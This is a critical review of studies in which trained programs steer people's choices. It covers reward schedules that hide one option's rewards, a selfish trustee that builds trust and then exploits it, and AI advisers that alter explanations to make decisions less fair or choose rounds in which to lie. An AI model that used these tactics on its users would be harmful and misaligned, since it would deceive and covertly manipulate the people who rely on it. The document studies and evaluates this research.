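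An open-loop adversary is easier to use and doesn't need a learner model after training, but it can't adapt to the individual. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations of the two-option task, the best fixed schedule they found produced a bias of 64% against a Q-learner, while a neural network that reacted to the learner's choices produced 70%. In principle, a reactive adversary can always do at least as well as a fixed schedule, since it could follow that same schedule whatever the learner chooses.

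That guarantee holds only if the model of the player is right. The schedules that Dan and Loewenstein designed for the wrong model produced biases of only 53% (fixed) and 52% (reactive).

Feedback doesn't always help, even with a perfect model. In the three-trial game, a closed-loop adversary can do no better than 58.7%. Whatever the learner picks on trial 1, the adversary should save the other option's reward for trial 3. Feedback matters more when the adversary still has many rewards to place and can hide the unwanted ones on trials when the player is likely to choose the other option.

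### A check on artificial learners

Dezfouli and colleagues tested the procedure on players whose decision rule they knew before applying it to people. They simulated 1,000 Q-learners with the settings Dan and Loewenstein had used, trained a learner model on their choices, and then trained a closed-loop adversary against the learner model. The adversary had no access to the Q-learners themselves or to the rule they followed.

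The adversary produced an average bias of 73.4% against the real Q-learners, almost the same as the 73.8% it produced against the learner model. This is in line with the 70% that Dan and Loewenstein got with an adversary designed specifically for Q-learning.

In the first half of simulated games, the adversary gave the target a few rewards and the other option none, which was enough to keep the learner's probability of choosing the target at around 70% to 80%. Toward the end, it used up the other option's rewards when the learner was more likely to pick the target, and it rewarded the target more often to offset any of these that the learner found. This strategy is a longer version of the best three-trial schedule.

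The strategy is specific to Q-learners. Against the learner model trained on human choices, the same adversary produced a bias of only 58.1%. Conversely, the adversary trained on the human imitation produced a bias of 55.2% against the imitation Q-learner. The adversaries had evidently learned more than a general trick that works on anything that learns from rewards, such as rewarding the target early.

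In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for the adversary's effect inside the model. They fitted networks with only four units to human choices so they could plot where the internal state settles under each type of input. In the two-option task, the adversary significantly shifted these resting points only for unrewarded choices. A larger network was just as easy to manipulate, but they could not tell from its internal state which responses the adversary had changed.

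The Q-learner check shows that the training steps work when the imitation is good, but a Q-learner is easy to imitate because it never changes its rule. Dezfouli and colleagues needed only five cells to copy it, half as many as for people, who may get bored, look for patterns or change their approach halfway through.

### From the model to a person

A closed-loop adversary needs an internal state to read, and a person doesn't supply one. The learner model therefore stays in the experiment as a shadow of the player. In the two-option task, each trial runs as follows:

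1. The adversary reads the learner model's current state, the trial number and the reward totals, and decides which options will pay.
2. The person chooses left or right and sees a smiley face for a reward or a sad face for none.
3. The web page sends the choice to a server, where the learner model takes in the choice and its reward and updates its state.

The person now makes the choices, but the learner model still calculates the probabilities and the adversary still uses them. If the model gives the target option a 90% chance and the person picks the other one, the model updates on the person's actual choice.

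Each real choice the person makes corrects the imitating model's record, so the record continues to match the person's game. But the adversary also needs the network's state, which represents the person's history based on how earlier players behaved after similar ones. Someone who has guessed that the rewards follow a plan may have made the same choices as someone who hasn't, and the adversary will treat them alike.

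In the trust task, the server follows the same cycle, except that the adversary sees the person's investment before deciding how much to return. The go/no-go trials came too quickly for messages to travel to a server and back, so the team ran that task's adversary in the player's browser. It didn't need a shadow because it was open-loop.

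## What did the trained adversaries do to real people?

Dezfouli and colleagues tested four trained adversaries on people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and all four changed the outcome in the intended direction.

| Adversary | People | What it controlled | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option | 157 | Which options paid on each trial | An even split of choices | Target chosen on 70% of trials, against 50% |
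| Go/no-go | 139 | Order of the shapes | Random order | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 |
| Trust, selfish | 209 | Share of the money returned | Random repayments and the fair adversary | Higher earnings for the adversary |
| Trust, fair | 155 | Share of the money returned | Random repayments and the selfish adversary | Smaller gap between the players' earnings |

### Seventy choices in a hundred

On average, people playing the two-option task against the adversary chose the target action on 70% of trials. If the adversary had no effect and people split their choices evenly, a result this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

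The same adversary produced a bias of 76.4% against the learner model. Measured from 50%, the bias in people was about three-quarters as large. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who were tested.

Donnellan (2021), in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, an article on CSIRO's website, describes the AI as "successful about 70% of the time". But a person choosing at random would pick the target half the time, so out of every 100 choices, the adversary added about 20 target choices to the 50 expected by chance.

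The study had no control group playing this task under a random schedule. That would matter if the target was always on the same side of the screen and people preferred that side regardless of rewards. The paper doesn't say whether the side varied, but a natural side preference anywhere near 20 points seems unlikely.

Individual results can also vary widely around an average of 70%. The hand-written program of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues produced almost the same average in this task, 69.8%, and their reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the individual results followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time.

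### Hiding rewards in plain sight

To find out what the adversary had learned, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the learner model again and plotted two of the games. In one, the adversary rewarded the target option on every trial until the model had settled on it. The adversary then rewarded that option only now and then, which hardly changed the model's choices and saved rewards for later.

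While the model kept choosing the target, the adversary used up the other option's rewards. The model never received these rewards, so they did not encourage it to switch. When the model did choose the other option, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a few trials to get the model to choose it again.

The placement of rewards can matter a lot. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a person picks the non-target option on 30% of trials. If its 25 rewards fall at random, the person will find seven or eight of them. If they all fall on trials where the person has only a 10% chance of picking that option, the person will find two or three. If the target's 25 rewards fall on trials where the person has an 85% chance of picking the target, the person will find about 21 of them. The target will then look far better to the person, even though both options carried the same number of rewards.

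This person would collect about 24 rewards, one fewer than someone choosing at random could expect. The PNAS paper reports what people chose but not what they earned, so its players may have lost a cent or two, or nothing.

The second plotted game shows a tactic against players who alternate. After trying the non-target option without success, the learner model tended to return to the target on the next trial. The adversary assigned a reward to the non-target option on exactly that trial, when the model was likely to miss it. Every visit to the non-target option therefore went unrewarded and gave the adversary another chance to do this. A player who made 25 such visits and always went straight back would miss the whole quota of non-target rewards. Exploring protects a player less if the adversary can predict when they will explore.

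Two simulated games are weak evidence about what happened to 157 people. The same adversary played against the people, but the paper doesn't analyse the schedules they received. The team also didn't remove tactics one at a time to see which ones produced the bias.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence from human players. Their program hid rewards in a similar way, and its 262 players found about three rewards on the target option for every one on the other. The less the players tried the other option, the more easily the program could hide that option's rewards, and the worse the option looked when they did try it.

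*Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the team designed its entries, describes earlier fixed schedules based on a similar idea. The designers assumed that people seldom switch right after a reward, so they placed rewards on the other option at those moments, when people were unlikely to choose it. Their best fixed schedule produced a bias of about 64%. In the 2019 button-pressing study, however, healthy people were more likely to switch right after a reward. A tactic that depends on such a habit may therefore fail in a slightly different task, which is a good reason to learn the habits from data on the task itself.

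People may not feel steered. When the designers tried their fixed schedules on colleagues, players kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic". This is only an anecdote, and the PNAS paper doesn't report asking its own participants whether they noticed anything.

### Two extra mistakes in the go/no-go task

The go/no-go adversary had much less control. It could only choose when the 35 no-go shapes appeared, and it couldn't react to the player. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives the no-go shapes as the 90% majority.) The 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors, counting both wrong presses and missed ones, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

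The adversary placed more of the no-go shapes toward the end of the task. When the shapes came in random order, people found it harder to hold back as the task went on, so they were more likely to respond by mistake to a late no-go shape.

However, the adversary couldn't save all the no-go shapes for the end. If all 35 came in the last 70 trials, half the shapes in that stretch would be no-go, and people would soon lose the habit of pressing. They would also have to stay alert for only a short time. Dezfouli and colleagues plotted a simulated game in which the no-go shapes appear throughout and become more frequent later.

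Placing no-go shapes late works only if people get worse over time, which doesn't always happen. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports on a similar task in four blocks. In a demanding version, people correctly held back on 59% of no-go shapes in the first block and 50% in the last. In an easier version, they stayed at about 65% throughout, so an adversary would gain nothing by saving no-go shapes for the end.

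Even in the demanding version, timing alone would add few errors. With 35 no-go shapes spread evenly over the four blocks, those people would make about 16 errors. Moving all 35 to the last block would raise that to 17.5, a 10% increase, and only if people didn't adapt to the change. The PNAS adversary raised errors by 23%. Its players may have tired faster, or the order may also have had some other effect. For example, long early stretches with few no-go shapes could make pressing more automatic, but the study didn't test this.

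### How much do 2.2 errors show?

Donnellan gives the increase as "almost 25%", which is close to the relative increase. In absolute terms, errors rose from 2.7% of trials to 3.3%. Even if every error was a press for a no-go shape, the failure rate on those shapes would have risen from 27% to 33%.

Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the number may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. This is a fair defence of the method, because the adversary found an order associated with more mistakes even though it couldn't see the player or change the rewards or the number of shapes. The result is weaker evidence that this kind of manipulation is dangerous.

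The effect could be fairly small despite being statistically significant. The comparison group apparently consisted of the 770 people whose data trained the learner model, while 139 people faced the adversary. With groups of these sizes, the result would pass the one-in-a-thousand threshold on the team's test if a random person facing the adversary had about a 59% chance of making more errors than a random person from the comparison group, counting ties as half.

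The averages also leave out careless players, because the cut-off at 32 errors apparently kept only about the best three-quarters of those who saw the random order. Some cut-off makes sense, since a person who pressed the space bar for every shape would make exactly 35 errors.

This cut-off is based on the number of errors, which the adversary was trying to raise. Someone who would make 30 errors with a random order and 33 with the adversary's order would count toward the average in the random-order group but be excluded from the adversary's group. The cut-off therefore probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. The paper doesn't report how many people the cut-off removed from each group, which would help settle this.

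A more serious problem is that the team collected the random-order data first, as training data, and tested the adversary later on a different group of workers. The team suggests that differences between groups of workers could explain why its adversaries did worse on people than in simulation. If so, such differences could also explain part of the 2.2 errors. Randomly assigning new workers to one order or the other would have ruled this out.

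### Buying trust and spending it

In the trust task, the adversary played the trustee, the investor's partner. The trustee in the training data returned random shares. (The paper calls it a "random investor", but people played the investors.) Investors generally put in more after a round in which this trustee had returned a larger share.

This gives a selfish trustee a reason to be generous early. Suppose a person invests 4 of their 20 units, so the trustee receives 12. If the trustee returns 75%, it gives up 9 units and the person ends the round with 25, which is 5 more than if they had kept everything. Each extra unit the person invests later brings the trustee 3, so the trustee recovers its 9 units if the person invests 3 extra units in total over the remaining rounds and gets nothing back for them.

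Returning the same percentage costs the trustee much more when the investment is large. If the person invests all 20 units, returning 75% costs the trustee 45. The trustee therefore gives up the least by being generous to people who have invested little, who also have the most room to increase their investments.

The selfish adversary learned to make high repayments at first, including shares of up to 75% for investors who had put in very little, and then cut them sharply. In the tenth round it returned nothing, since there were no later investments to lose.

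Against 209 people, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The paper shows the players' totals in a bar chart, without stating the amounts. In the supplement, Dezfouli and colleagues plot the selfish adversary's average earnings in simulated games under various training settings, on a scale from 260 to 300 units. Both trust adversaries did slightly worse against people than in simulation.

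Those simulated earnings are high. If an investor invested all 20 units every round and the trustee always returned half the proceeds, each would finish with 300. A selfish trustee can earn nearly as much from less trusting investors, at their expense. If it finished with 280 units, an investor who put in an average of 12 units a round would have 160, compared with 200 for someone who never invested. An investor who averaged 14 would break even.

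However, an adversary could earn more than the random trustee without influencing anyone, just by keeping more of the money, because the random trustee returned half on average. If people invested 10 units in every round no matter what the trustee did, the random trustee would collect about 150 units over the game, and a trustee that never returned anything would collect 300.

The early repayments are better evidence of steering, because they would be a pure loss if people didn't respond to them. A stronger test, which the study didn't include, would compare the adversary with a trustee following a simple selfish rule, such as returning half for seven rounds and then nothing.

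### An adversary trained to be fair

When 155 people played with the fair adversary, the gap between the two players' total earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or the selfish adversary.

A little algebra shows what this required. If the person invests x units and the trustee returns a share f of the tripled amount, the two finish the round level when

20 − x + 3xf = 3x(1 − f)

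The left side is what the person has at the end of the round and the right side is what the trustee keeps. Solving for f gives

f = 2/3 − 10/(3x)

| Investment | Share to return | Each player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 15 |
| 10 | 33% | 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 30 |

The trained adversary came close to this rule for investments of about 10 units, returning around 30% on average. None of its five possible repayments was 30%, so it had to reach that average by varying its repayments over several rounds.

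If the person invests less than 5 units, the trustee can't close the gap in earnings even by keeping everything. In early rounds, the fair adversary responded to such small investments with high repayments. This widened the gap at first, because the investor was already ahead, but it also encouraged larger investments, which made it possible to balance the totals later. People playing with this adversary did invest more as the rounds went on.

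CSIRO presents this result as evidence that the method can also "build trust", but the selfish adversary built trust too, then exploited it. The same learner model was equally useful for both aims. A person who receives generous early repayments can't predict from them how the adversary will behave later.

Equal earnings can also be a bad outcome. Someone who invests 5 units and gets nothing back loses those 5 and ends the round with 15, the same as the trustee. Under the fair adversary's training score, this is no worse than both players ending with 30.

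People could even earn less with a fair partner than with a random one. An investor who puts in 10 units gets back 15 on average from the random trustee and finishes the round with 25. With an even split, the investor finishes with 20, and the other 20 goes to a computer program. A version meant to help people would need a training score that counts how well the person does, not only how the two players compare.

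### Small stakes and a single session

Participants were all online workers paid a base of 40 cents. They earned another cent for each reward in the two-option task and for each unit in the trust task, so an investor who kept everything would earn an extra $2. They earned no bonus for accuracy in the go/no-go task, so it is unclear whether they would have made the same extra mistakes if each one had cost them money.

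Each test also ended with the game, and nobody checked afterward whether people who had settled on the target would keep preferring it under a different schedule, or whether investors trusted their next partner less after meeting the selfish adversary. The study doesn't show how people would do on a second attempt or after a warning that someone was arranging the rewards. A warning could matter a good deal in the two-option task, where a suspicious player might start checking the other option at irregular intervals.

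All the adversaries had finished training before they were tested on people, and the go/no-go adversary received no responses at all. Public accounts of the study made them sound more adaptive than they were. Donnellan writes that in each experiment the machine "learned from participants' responses". The same article calls the situations "limited and unrealistic", which is a better guide to the results than Dezfouli's comment in CSIRO's news release that the implications are "potentially quite staggering".

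### Has anyone repeated the tests?

No other team appears to have run the trained adversaries on new people, although Dezfouli and colleagues released their anonymised data. George, Iyer and colleagues later analysed what an adversary changes inside a fitted network, but did not test one on new people.

The closest thing to an independent check is the competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced. It used the same two-option task, budget and pay, and also recruited Mechanical Turk workers. The organisers assigned people to schedules at random, but sent more of them to schedules that were doing well. Two slightly different versions of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' program produced biases of 70.4% and 69.2%. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' report, also found that designers could shape people's choices in this task.

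These results make it unlikely that the PNAS figure of 70% was a fluke of one sample, although the schedules came from other designers. The go/no-go and trust results have no comparable support. Such support matters most for the go/no-go result, because the groups were tested at different times and the difference of 2.2 errors between them could easily shrink in a randomised repeat.

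## Do trained adversaries beat reward schedules designed by hand?

In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein compared the two approaches in simulation, with a Q-learner as the player. They designed one schedule using common sense and used a computer to optimise the other four.

| Schedule | Model it was designed for | Bias on the Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, made by hand | None | 55% |
| Fixed, optimised | Q-learning | 64% |
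| Reactive, optimised | Q-learning | 70% |
| Fixed, optimised | CATIE | 53% |
| Reactive, optimised | CATIE | 52% |

CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) is a model of human choice by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev of the Technion in Israel. In the model, people mostly judge an option by the rewards it gave after similar recent sequences of outcomes, but sometimes they follow a trend, repeat their last choice or choose at random.

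The hand-designed schedule is based on the primacy effect, with the target's rewards first and the other option's last. The learner moves toward the target over the first 25 trials and toward the other option by roughly the same amount over the last 25. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from the 50 trials in between, while the early preference is fading.

The schedules designed for CATIE did even worse, presumably because they exploit a memory for sequences that a Q-learner doesn't have.

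Dezfouli and colleagues found the same thing when they swapped their adversaries' opponents. The adversary trained on the model imitating people kept only about a fifth of its effect, measured as distance from 50%, against the model imitating Q-learners. The adversary trained for Q-learners kept about a third of its effect against the model imitating people.

The human-trained adversary reached 55.2%, no better than the hand-made schedule did on a Q-learner with the same settings. An adversary trained for hundreds of thousands of steps against the wrong model may therefore do no better than a rule of thumb.

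### Which model is right for people?

A Q-learner poorly predicts how people react to a rare win. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) analysed a large set of experiments in which a risky option occasionally paid off. After a win, people were fairly likely to choose the risky option again on the next trial. The probability that they chose it dropped to its lowest point one trial later, rose for about 15 trials and then fell again. A win would raise a Q-learner's probability of choosing the option once, and the effect would then fade.

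The paper attributes the wave to a combination of three habits. People look for patterns, surprises prompt them to change what they are doing, and a bad experience with an option keeps them away from it, so they don't find out if it has improved. This last habit, called the hot stove effect, is useful to anyone who wants to hide rewards on an option.

An earlier paper, *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015), proposed that people usually follow sequences of outcomes and sometimes respond to trends. CATIE combines both tendencies.

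Dan and Loewenstein's competition tested such ideas on people. Researchers could enter a fixed list of rewards or a program that reacted to each player, and had to say whether their design came from a quantitative model or from psychological principles and intuition. To help entrants fit models, the organisers published data from 400 people who had played various fixed schedules. In the competition, 3,521 people each faced a single entry.

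According to a press release from Technion UK (2025), the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE was therefore a better guide to human behavior than Q-learning, although it was the wrong model for a simulated Q-learner.

However, that ranking can only apply to the fixed schedules, because both reactive programs entered by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues beat every fixed one. The comparison with schedules designed by intuition is also less clear than the press release suggests. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best fixed schedule, designed by intuition, produced a bias of about 64%, not significantly different from that of the winning fixed schedule. Both accounts can be true if the organisers compared the CATIE schedule with the intuitive entries as a group.

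The best fixed schedule produced a bias of about 65%, judging by its distance from the reactive winners, and a designer with good intuitions could nearly match it. In the press release, Loewenstein says that models can influence behaviour "reliably" and compares using choice models to engineers' use of mathematics to build bridges, but that comparison overstates what the models achieved.

### A rhythm that stops when the player strays

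The winning programs were two versions of RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). The designers got the idea from colleagues who thought they had figured out the logic of the team's fixed schedules, and set out to give players a logic to find.

RaCaS counts the player's choices of the target and rewards them at regular intervals:

| Trials | When the target pays |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second choice |
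| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

If the player picks the other option, the sequence stops until the player commits to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, RaCaS switches to an easier version of the pattern. It places the other option's rewards on trials when the target also has a reward, or leaves them until the end of the game.

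By this timetable, someone who always picked the target would collect its 25 rewards by around trial 90 and never receive the other option's rewards. Most people sometimes picked the other option, and the actual schedule depended on their choices and on how many rewards remained.

The average bias of 69.8% was a large effect by the usual standards in psychology. Cohen's d, the distance from 50% divided by the spread between individuals, was 1.16. The bias also grew during most of the game.

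Luck is an unlikely explanation for the best entry's score, although it often contributes when there are many entries. Two nearly identical programs, tested on different people, both finished ahead of everything else.

RaCaS could react to the player's choices, which gave it an advantage over the fixed schedules separate from its rhythm. In the 2019 simulations, reacting gained six percentage points against a Q-learner, slightly more than the roughly five by which RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule. A fair test of intuition against models would compare reactive programs with each other. RaCaS beat the other reactive entries, but an entry based on a good model can still lose if its designer used a poor method for finding schedules.

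### Is it the rhythm that attracts people?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. A Q-learner becomes less likely to choose the target during a long gap between rewards. If its learning rate is 0.5, β is 2, the other option is worth 0, and a reward has just raised the target's value to 0.6, it will pick the target again with a probability of 77%. After four unrewarded choices of the target, the value is below 0.04 and the probability is down to 52%. A person who has noticed that every fifth choice is rewarded would instead be more confident that the next one will be.

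But this depends on the learning rate. At 0.1, the Q-learner would still pick the target with 69% probability after the four misses, even though it doesn't track rhythm.

A bigger difficulty is that RaCaS also made the other option's rewards harder to find. The average choices and earnings imply that players found a reward on roughly 27% of their target choices and 21% of their other choices, although each option carried rewards on exactly 25% of trials. The difference was larger early in the game because RaCaS placed no rewards on the other option then. A player who cared only about how often each option had rewarded them would therefore have preferred the target too.

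Staying with the target could also be a sensible response to the rules that RaCaS enforced, because a player who strayed had to wait longer for the next target reward. Players could want to avoid that delay even if they had no preference for patterns.

The team acknowledges that its experiment can't separate the appeal of predictability from the feeling of being in control or the satisfaction of a correct guess. Players may also have preferred the target because they disliked risk and its rewards seemed less uncertain. The team suggests asking players how much control they felt, testing whether they can reproduce the pattern, and comparing programs that differ in how regular their rewards are.

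The last of these suggestions would be the most useful. One version could change only the timing of rewards in RaCaS, giving the target the same number in each stage but at irregular intervals. If the bias stayed near 70%, hiding the other option's rewards would be enough to explain the result.

Reaction times offer a little more evidence. Players chose the target faster than the other option, and this difference correlated with the strength of their bias. The team thinks this is a sign that regularity made people explore less. It could equally reflect habit, since people tend to be quicker at whatever they do most often.

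### Seventy per cent by two routes

The trained adversary in the PNAS study also produced a bias of 70% in people. The equal figures don't establish that the two programs are equally effective, because each was tested in a separate study, without random assignment between them. Both studies recruited people from Mechanical Turk, but the two groups may have differed in experience, attention or patience.

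Even if the groups were perfectly matched, the results would be too imprecise to rank. If individuals varied as much in the PNAS study as they did under RaCaS, the margin of error on the difference between groups of 157 and 262 people would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. Detecting a true difference of three points would take about 500 people in each group.

The tactics are easier to compare than the scores:

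| | RaCaS | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A hypothesis about regularity | Choices of 484 people |
| Early rewards on the target | Every second choice | Every trial, until the player settles |
| Later rewards on the target | At longer, countable intervals | Now and then |
| Rewards on the other option | When the target also pays, or at the end | When the player is likely to pick the target |
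| When the player strays | Stops the rhythm | Rewards the target more often for a while |

Both programs reward the target heavily at first, then less often, and both use up the other option's rewards when the player isn't choosing it. The adversary learned these tactics without being told to use them. Two very different design processes produced the same tactics, which suggests that hiding rewards matters a good deal in this task.

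When the player strays, though, RaCaS withholds rewards until the player comes back, while the trained adversary offers more. Both produced a bias of about 70%, so we can't tell from the bias alone which response works better, or whether either is needed.

RaCaS is easier to learn from than the trained adversary because its designers wrote down their hypothesis before the test. Its success doesn't prove the hypothesis, but other researchers know which parts of the program to change to test it. Dezfouli and colleagues formed their hypothesis about the trained adversary afterwards, when they looked at its simulated games.

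George and colleagues have tried to make that analysis more systematic, and propose using their four-unit networks to audit reward schedules for covert steering. The shift they found after unrewarded choices has a parallel in RaCaS, which, if its designers are right, gives people a reason to tolerate several unrewarded choices in a row.

A trained adversary can find tactics nobody thought of, but only ones that exploit habits the learner model has picked up. If the 484 people in the training data rarely encountered steady rhythms, the model had little data on how people respond to them, and the adversary's training would not have favored them.

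The two methods also require different work from their designers. Building RaCaS took psychological insight, informal tests on colleagues and code that its designers say was more complicated than they had expected. Several of its settings were arbitrary, so the team treats 69.8% as a lower bound on what such a program could do. That is reasonable for this task, because someone could tune the intervals, but the team concedes that the effect may be weaker in everyday life, where conditions are more complicated.

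### What following the rhythm cost

RaCaS players earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random, although those who split their choices fairly evenly did better. Judging from the averages, about a quarter of the players split their choices this way.

RaCaS was near the top for steering, but its players earned some of the lowest reward totals of any entry. People with balanced choices averaged 28 rewards under RaCaS, compared with 30.6 under the rival schedules.

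How much steering reduces people's earnings depends on when the program places rewards on the non-target option, so stronger steering need not reduce earnings more. RaCaS often places them on trials when the target is also rewarded. Someone who always chooses the target loses nothing on those trials, but the overlap lowers the maximum anyone could earn. If the program instead places them on trials when the target has no reward, that person misses money they could have collected. Two programs with the same bias can therefore offer quite different opportunities to earn, which is one reason to report earnings alongside bias. The PNAS study reports only bias for this task, so its adversary can't be compared with RaCaS on earnings.

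### Steering as a test of models

Dan and Loewenstein propose ranking models of choice by how well the reward schedules designed with them steer people, which was their scientific reason for running a competition. Researchers usually compare these models by how much of the variation in people's behaviour each one explains. But a model with more adjustable parameters can fit more of that variation by chance, and there is no agreed way to correct for this. The data also tend to come from a narrow range of conditions. Under the proposed ranking, a formula with two parameters can be compared on equal terms with a network that has hundreds, or with a designer who uses no model.

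Such a ranking, however, reflects both the model and the method used to search for schedules. No computer can check every possible schedule, so a good model with a weak search could lose to a worse model with a strong one. RaCaS complicates the ranking further because it won without making any numerical prediction about what a player would do next.

A model can also steer people's choices well while being wrong about much of human behaviour, because choosing between two schedules only requires identifying the better one. For example, it could overestimate the bias from both by ten points and still pick correctly.

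Researchers could also test a learner model by running RaCaS against it. This would need no new participants, because the program's code and the data from the PNAS study are public. If the model chose the target much less often than people did (69.8%), it would be missing something that RaCaS exploits. Researchers could then add choices made under regular schedules to the training data, retrain the adversary, and see whether it starts using regular schedules of its own.

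## Does the method work on people who take advice from AI?

With an AI adviser, a designer can steer people by changing what the adviser recommends, how it explains its recommendations, or when it makes mistakes, rather than by arranging rewards.

Three studies have adapted the method to people who take advice from AI. In 2023, Lu, Li and colleagues studied when an adviser's errors do most to stop people relying on it (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*). In 2024, Li and Yin altered an adviser's explanations (*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*). Musaffar and colleagues put their quiz adviser, which chooses in each round whether to lie, into real teams.

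| Study | Model of people | What the attacker controls | People who faced the attacker | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin, harmful aim | Small neural network | Scores in the explanation | 310 | Standard explanations | Less fair decisions in three of four tasks |
| Li and Yin, benign aim | Same | Same | 276 | Standard explanations | More accurate decisions in three of four tasks |
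| Lu and colleagues | Hidden levels of trust | When the adviser errs | None, only simulated people | Four simple timing rules | Higher attacker scores at moderate cost |
| Musaffar and colleagues | Formula or neural network | Whether the adviser lies | 75, in 25 teams | Rounds before the attack | Lower scores, significantly so only with the network |

### Explanations built to persuade

Li and Yin's participants made yes-or-no judgements with a recommendation from an AI. They decided whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% on reoffending to 86% on toxicity.

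Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored every feature of the case by how far it had pushed the AI toward yes or no. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate such scores from the AI's behaviour.

To learn how people use these explanations, the team collected 15 judgements from each of 272 people. For each task, it trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The networks predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of a simple rule, such as predicting that people always follow the AI.

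Unlike the learner model in the PNAS study, these networks have no memory, so they can't represent someone who trusts the AI less after a bad recommendation. But some participants in the training data saw explanations in which the team had randomly removed or exaggerated scores, so the networks had at least some evidence of how people respond to unusual explanations.

The model treats each judgement separately, so the attacker doesn't have to plan ahead and doesn't need reinforcement learning. A computer adjusts the scores in small steps until the model predicts the target decision, but the scores must still add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation.

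That is a loose limit. In a made-up example, the AI predicts a high income and the attacker wants people to disagree. Scores of +0.6 for education, −0.3 for working hours and −0.2 for occupation would be allowed because they total +0.1, but they give a reader two reasons to doubt the recommendation. The search also starts from random numbers, and nothing keeps it close to the original explanation, so the result may have no connection with the AI's reasons.

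In the harmful test, the target decision depended on a person's group. The attacker tried to get participants to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the text tasks, the targets depended on a text's political leaning or on the race of the people it attacked. Li and Yin randomly assigned participants to see altered, LIME or SHAP explanations, and kept the AI recommendation for each case the same across the three groups.

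The researchers then measured how far two error rates differed between the groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a prediction that someone would reoffend when they didn't, and a false negative is a prediction that someone wouldn't reoffend when they did. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the biased text task. The evidence was weaker for toxic text (p below 0.1).

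Three of the eight comparisons, covering two error rates in each of four tasks, passed the usual 5% significance threshold. This is reasonable evidence that explanations alone can make decisions less fair, but the attack didn't work on every measure. If it worked in a court or a bank, it would mainly harm the defendant or the loan applicant rather than the person being steered.

### Steering people toward better answers

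In the benign test, explanations were designed to steer people towards the answer from a formula that combines a person's independent judgement with the AI's recommendation. This combination was generally more accurate than either alone. The explanations significantly improved people's accuracy on income, reoffending and biased text, but made no significant difference on toxic text, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

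The benign result rests on a weaker comparison. The team recruited the participants for the benign test in a separate round and apparently compared them with the LIME and SHAP groups from the harmful test, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

If the software can already compute a better answer, a simpler alternative is to show people that answer and where it came from. Unless we also test this alternative, we don't know whether steering people through the explanation has any advantage. Steering does mislead people who think they are reading the AI's reasons.

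*From Text to Trust* (2025) avoids part of this problem. It also fits a behaviour model to human decisions, but uses it to choose which of several analyses written by a language model to show next. The aim is for people to follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Did people notice?

Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything abnormal about the altered explanations. Participants rated explanations on five-point scales for qualities such as transparency, usefulness and similarity to their own reasoning. They rated the altered explanations about the same as the standard ones, whether the aim was harmful or benign.

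Similar ratings are only indirect evidence. The survey asked what people thought of the explanations, and someone can find an explanation odd and still rate it as useful. Each participant also saw only one type of explanation, so they couldn't compare false ones with standard ones. Standard explanations may have seemed just as strange, since many earlier studies found that people struggle to use them well. A direct test would warn people that some explanations are false and ask them to identify those.

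*When AI Persuades* (2026) has a similar limitation because it measures the success of misleading explanations by how much people say they trust the AI. Its explanations follow hand-designed framings and don't use a learned model of the reader.

### When an adviser's mistakes do most damage

An attacker may also want people to ignore a good adviser. Lu and colleagues had people identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI that was normally 96% accurate. The attacker could add noise to a photograph so that the AI named the wrong bird.

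The team first ran a pilot study to learn which birds people found easy. In it, 179 people identified birds without help, and the team took agreement among them as a sign of confidence. A network trained on these answers could tell high-confidence photographs from low-confidence ones with 87% accuracy.

In the main experiment, 225 people each identified 26 birds from photographs. The team forced the AI to make errors on five of the first 16, chosen either at random or because people were likely to be most confident about them. The AI made no errors on the last ten, which the team used to measure how much people still relied on it.

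People agreed with the AI less often in those last ten tasks if its earlier errors had been on easy photographs (p = 0.031). It made no clear difference whether the AI had named a random wrong bird or the least likely one. People presumably lose more trust in an adviser after a mistake they can see for themselves than after one they can't check.

The effect was small. Timing accounted for about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, and the difference in the trust they reported was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Every group faced attacks, so the experiment can compare ways of timing errors but can't show how much the errors reduced reliance overall.

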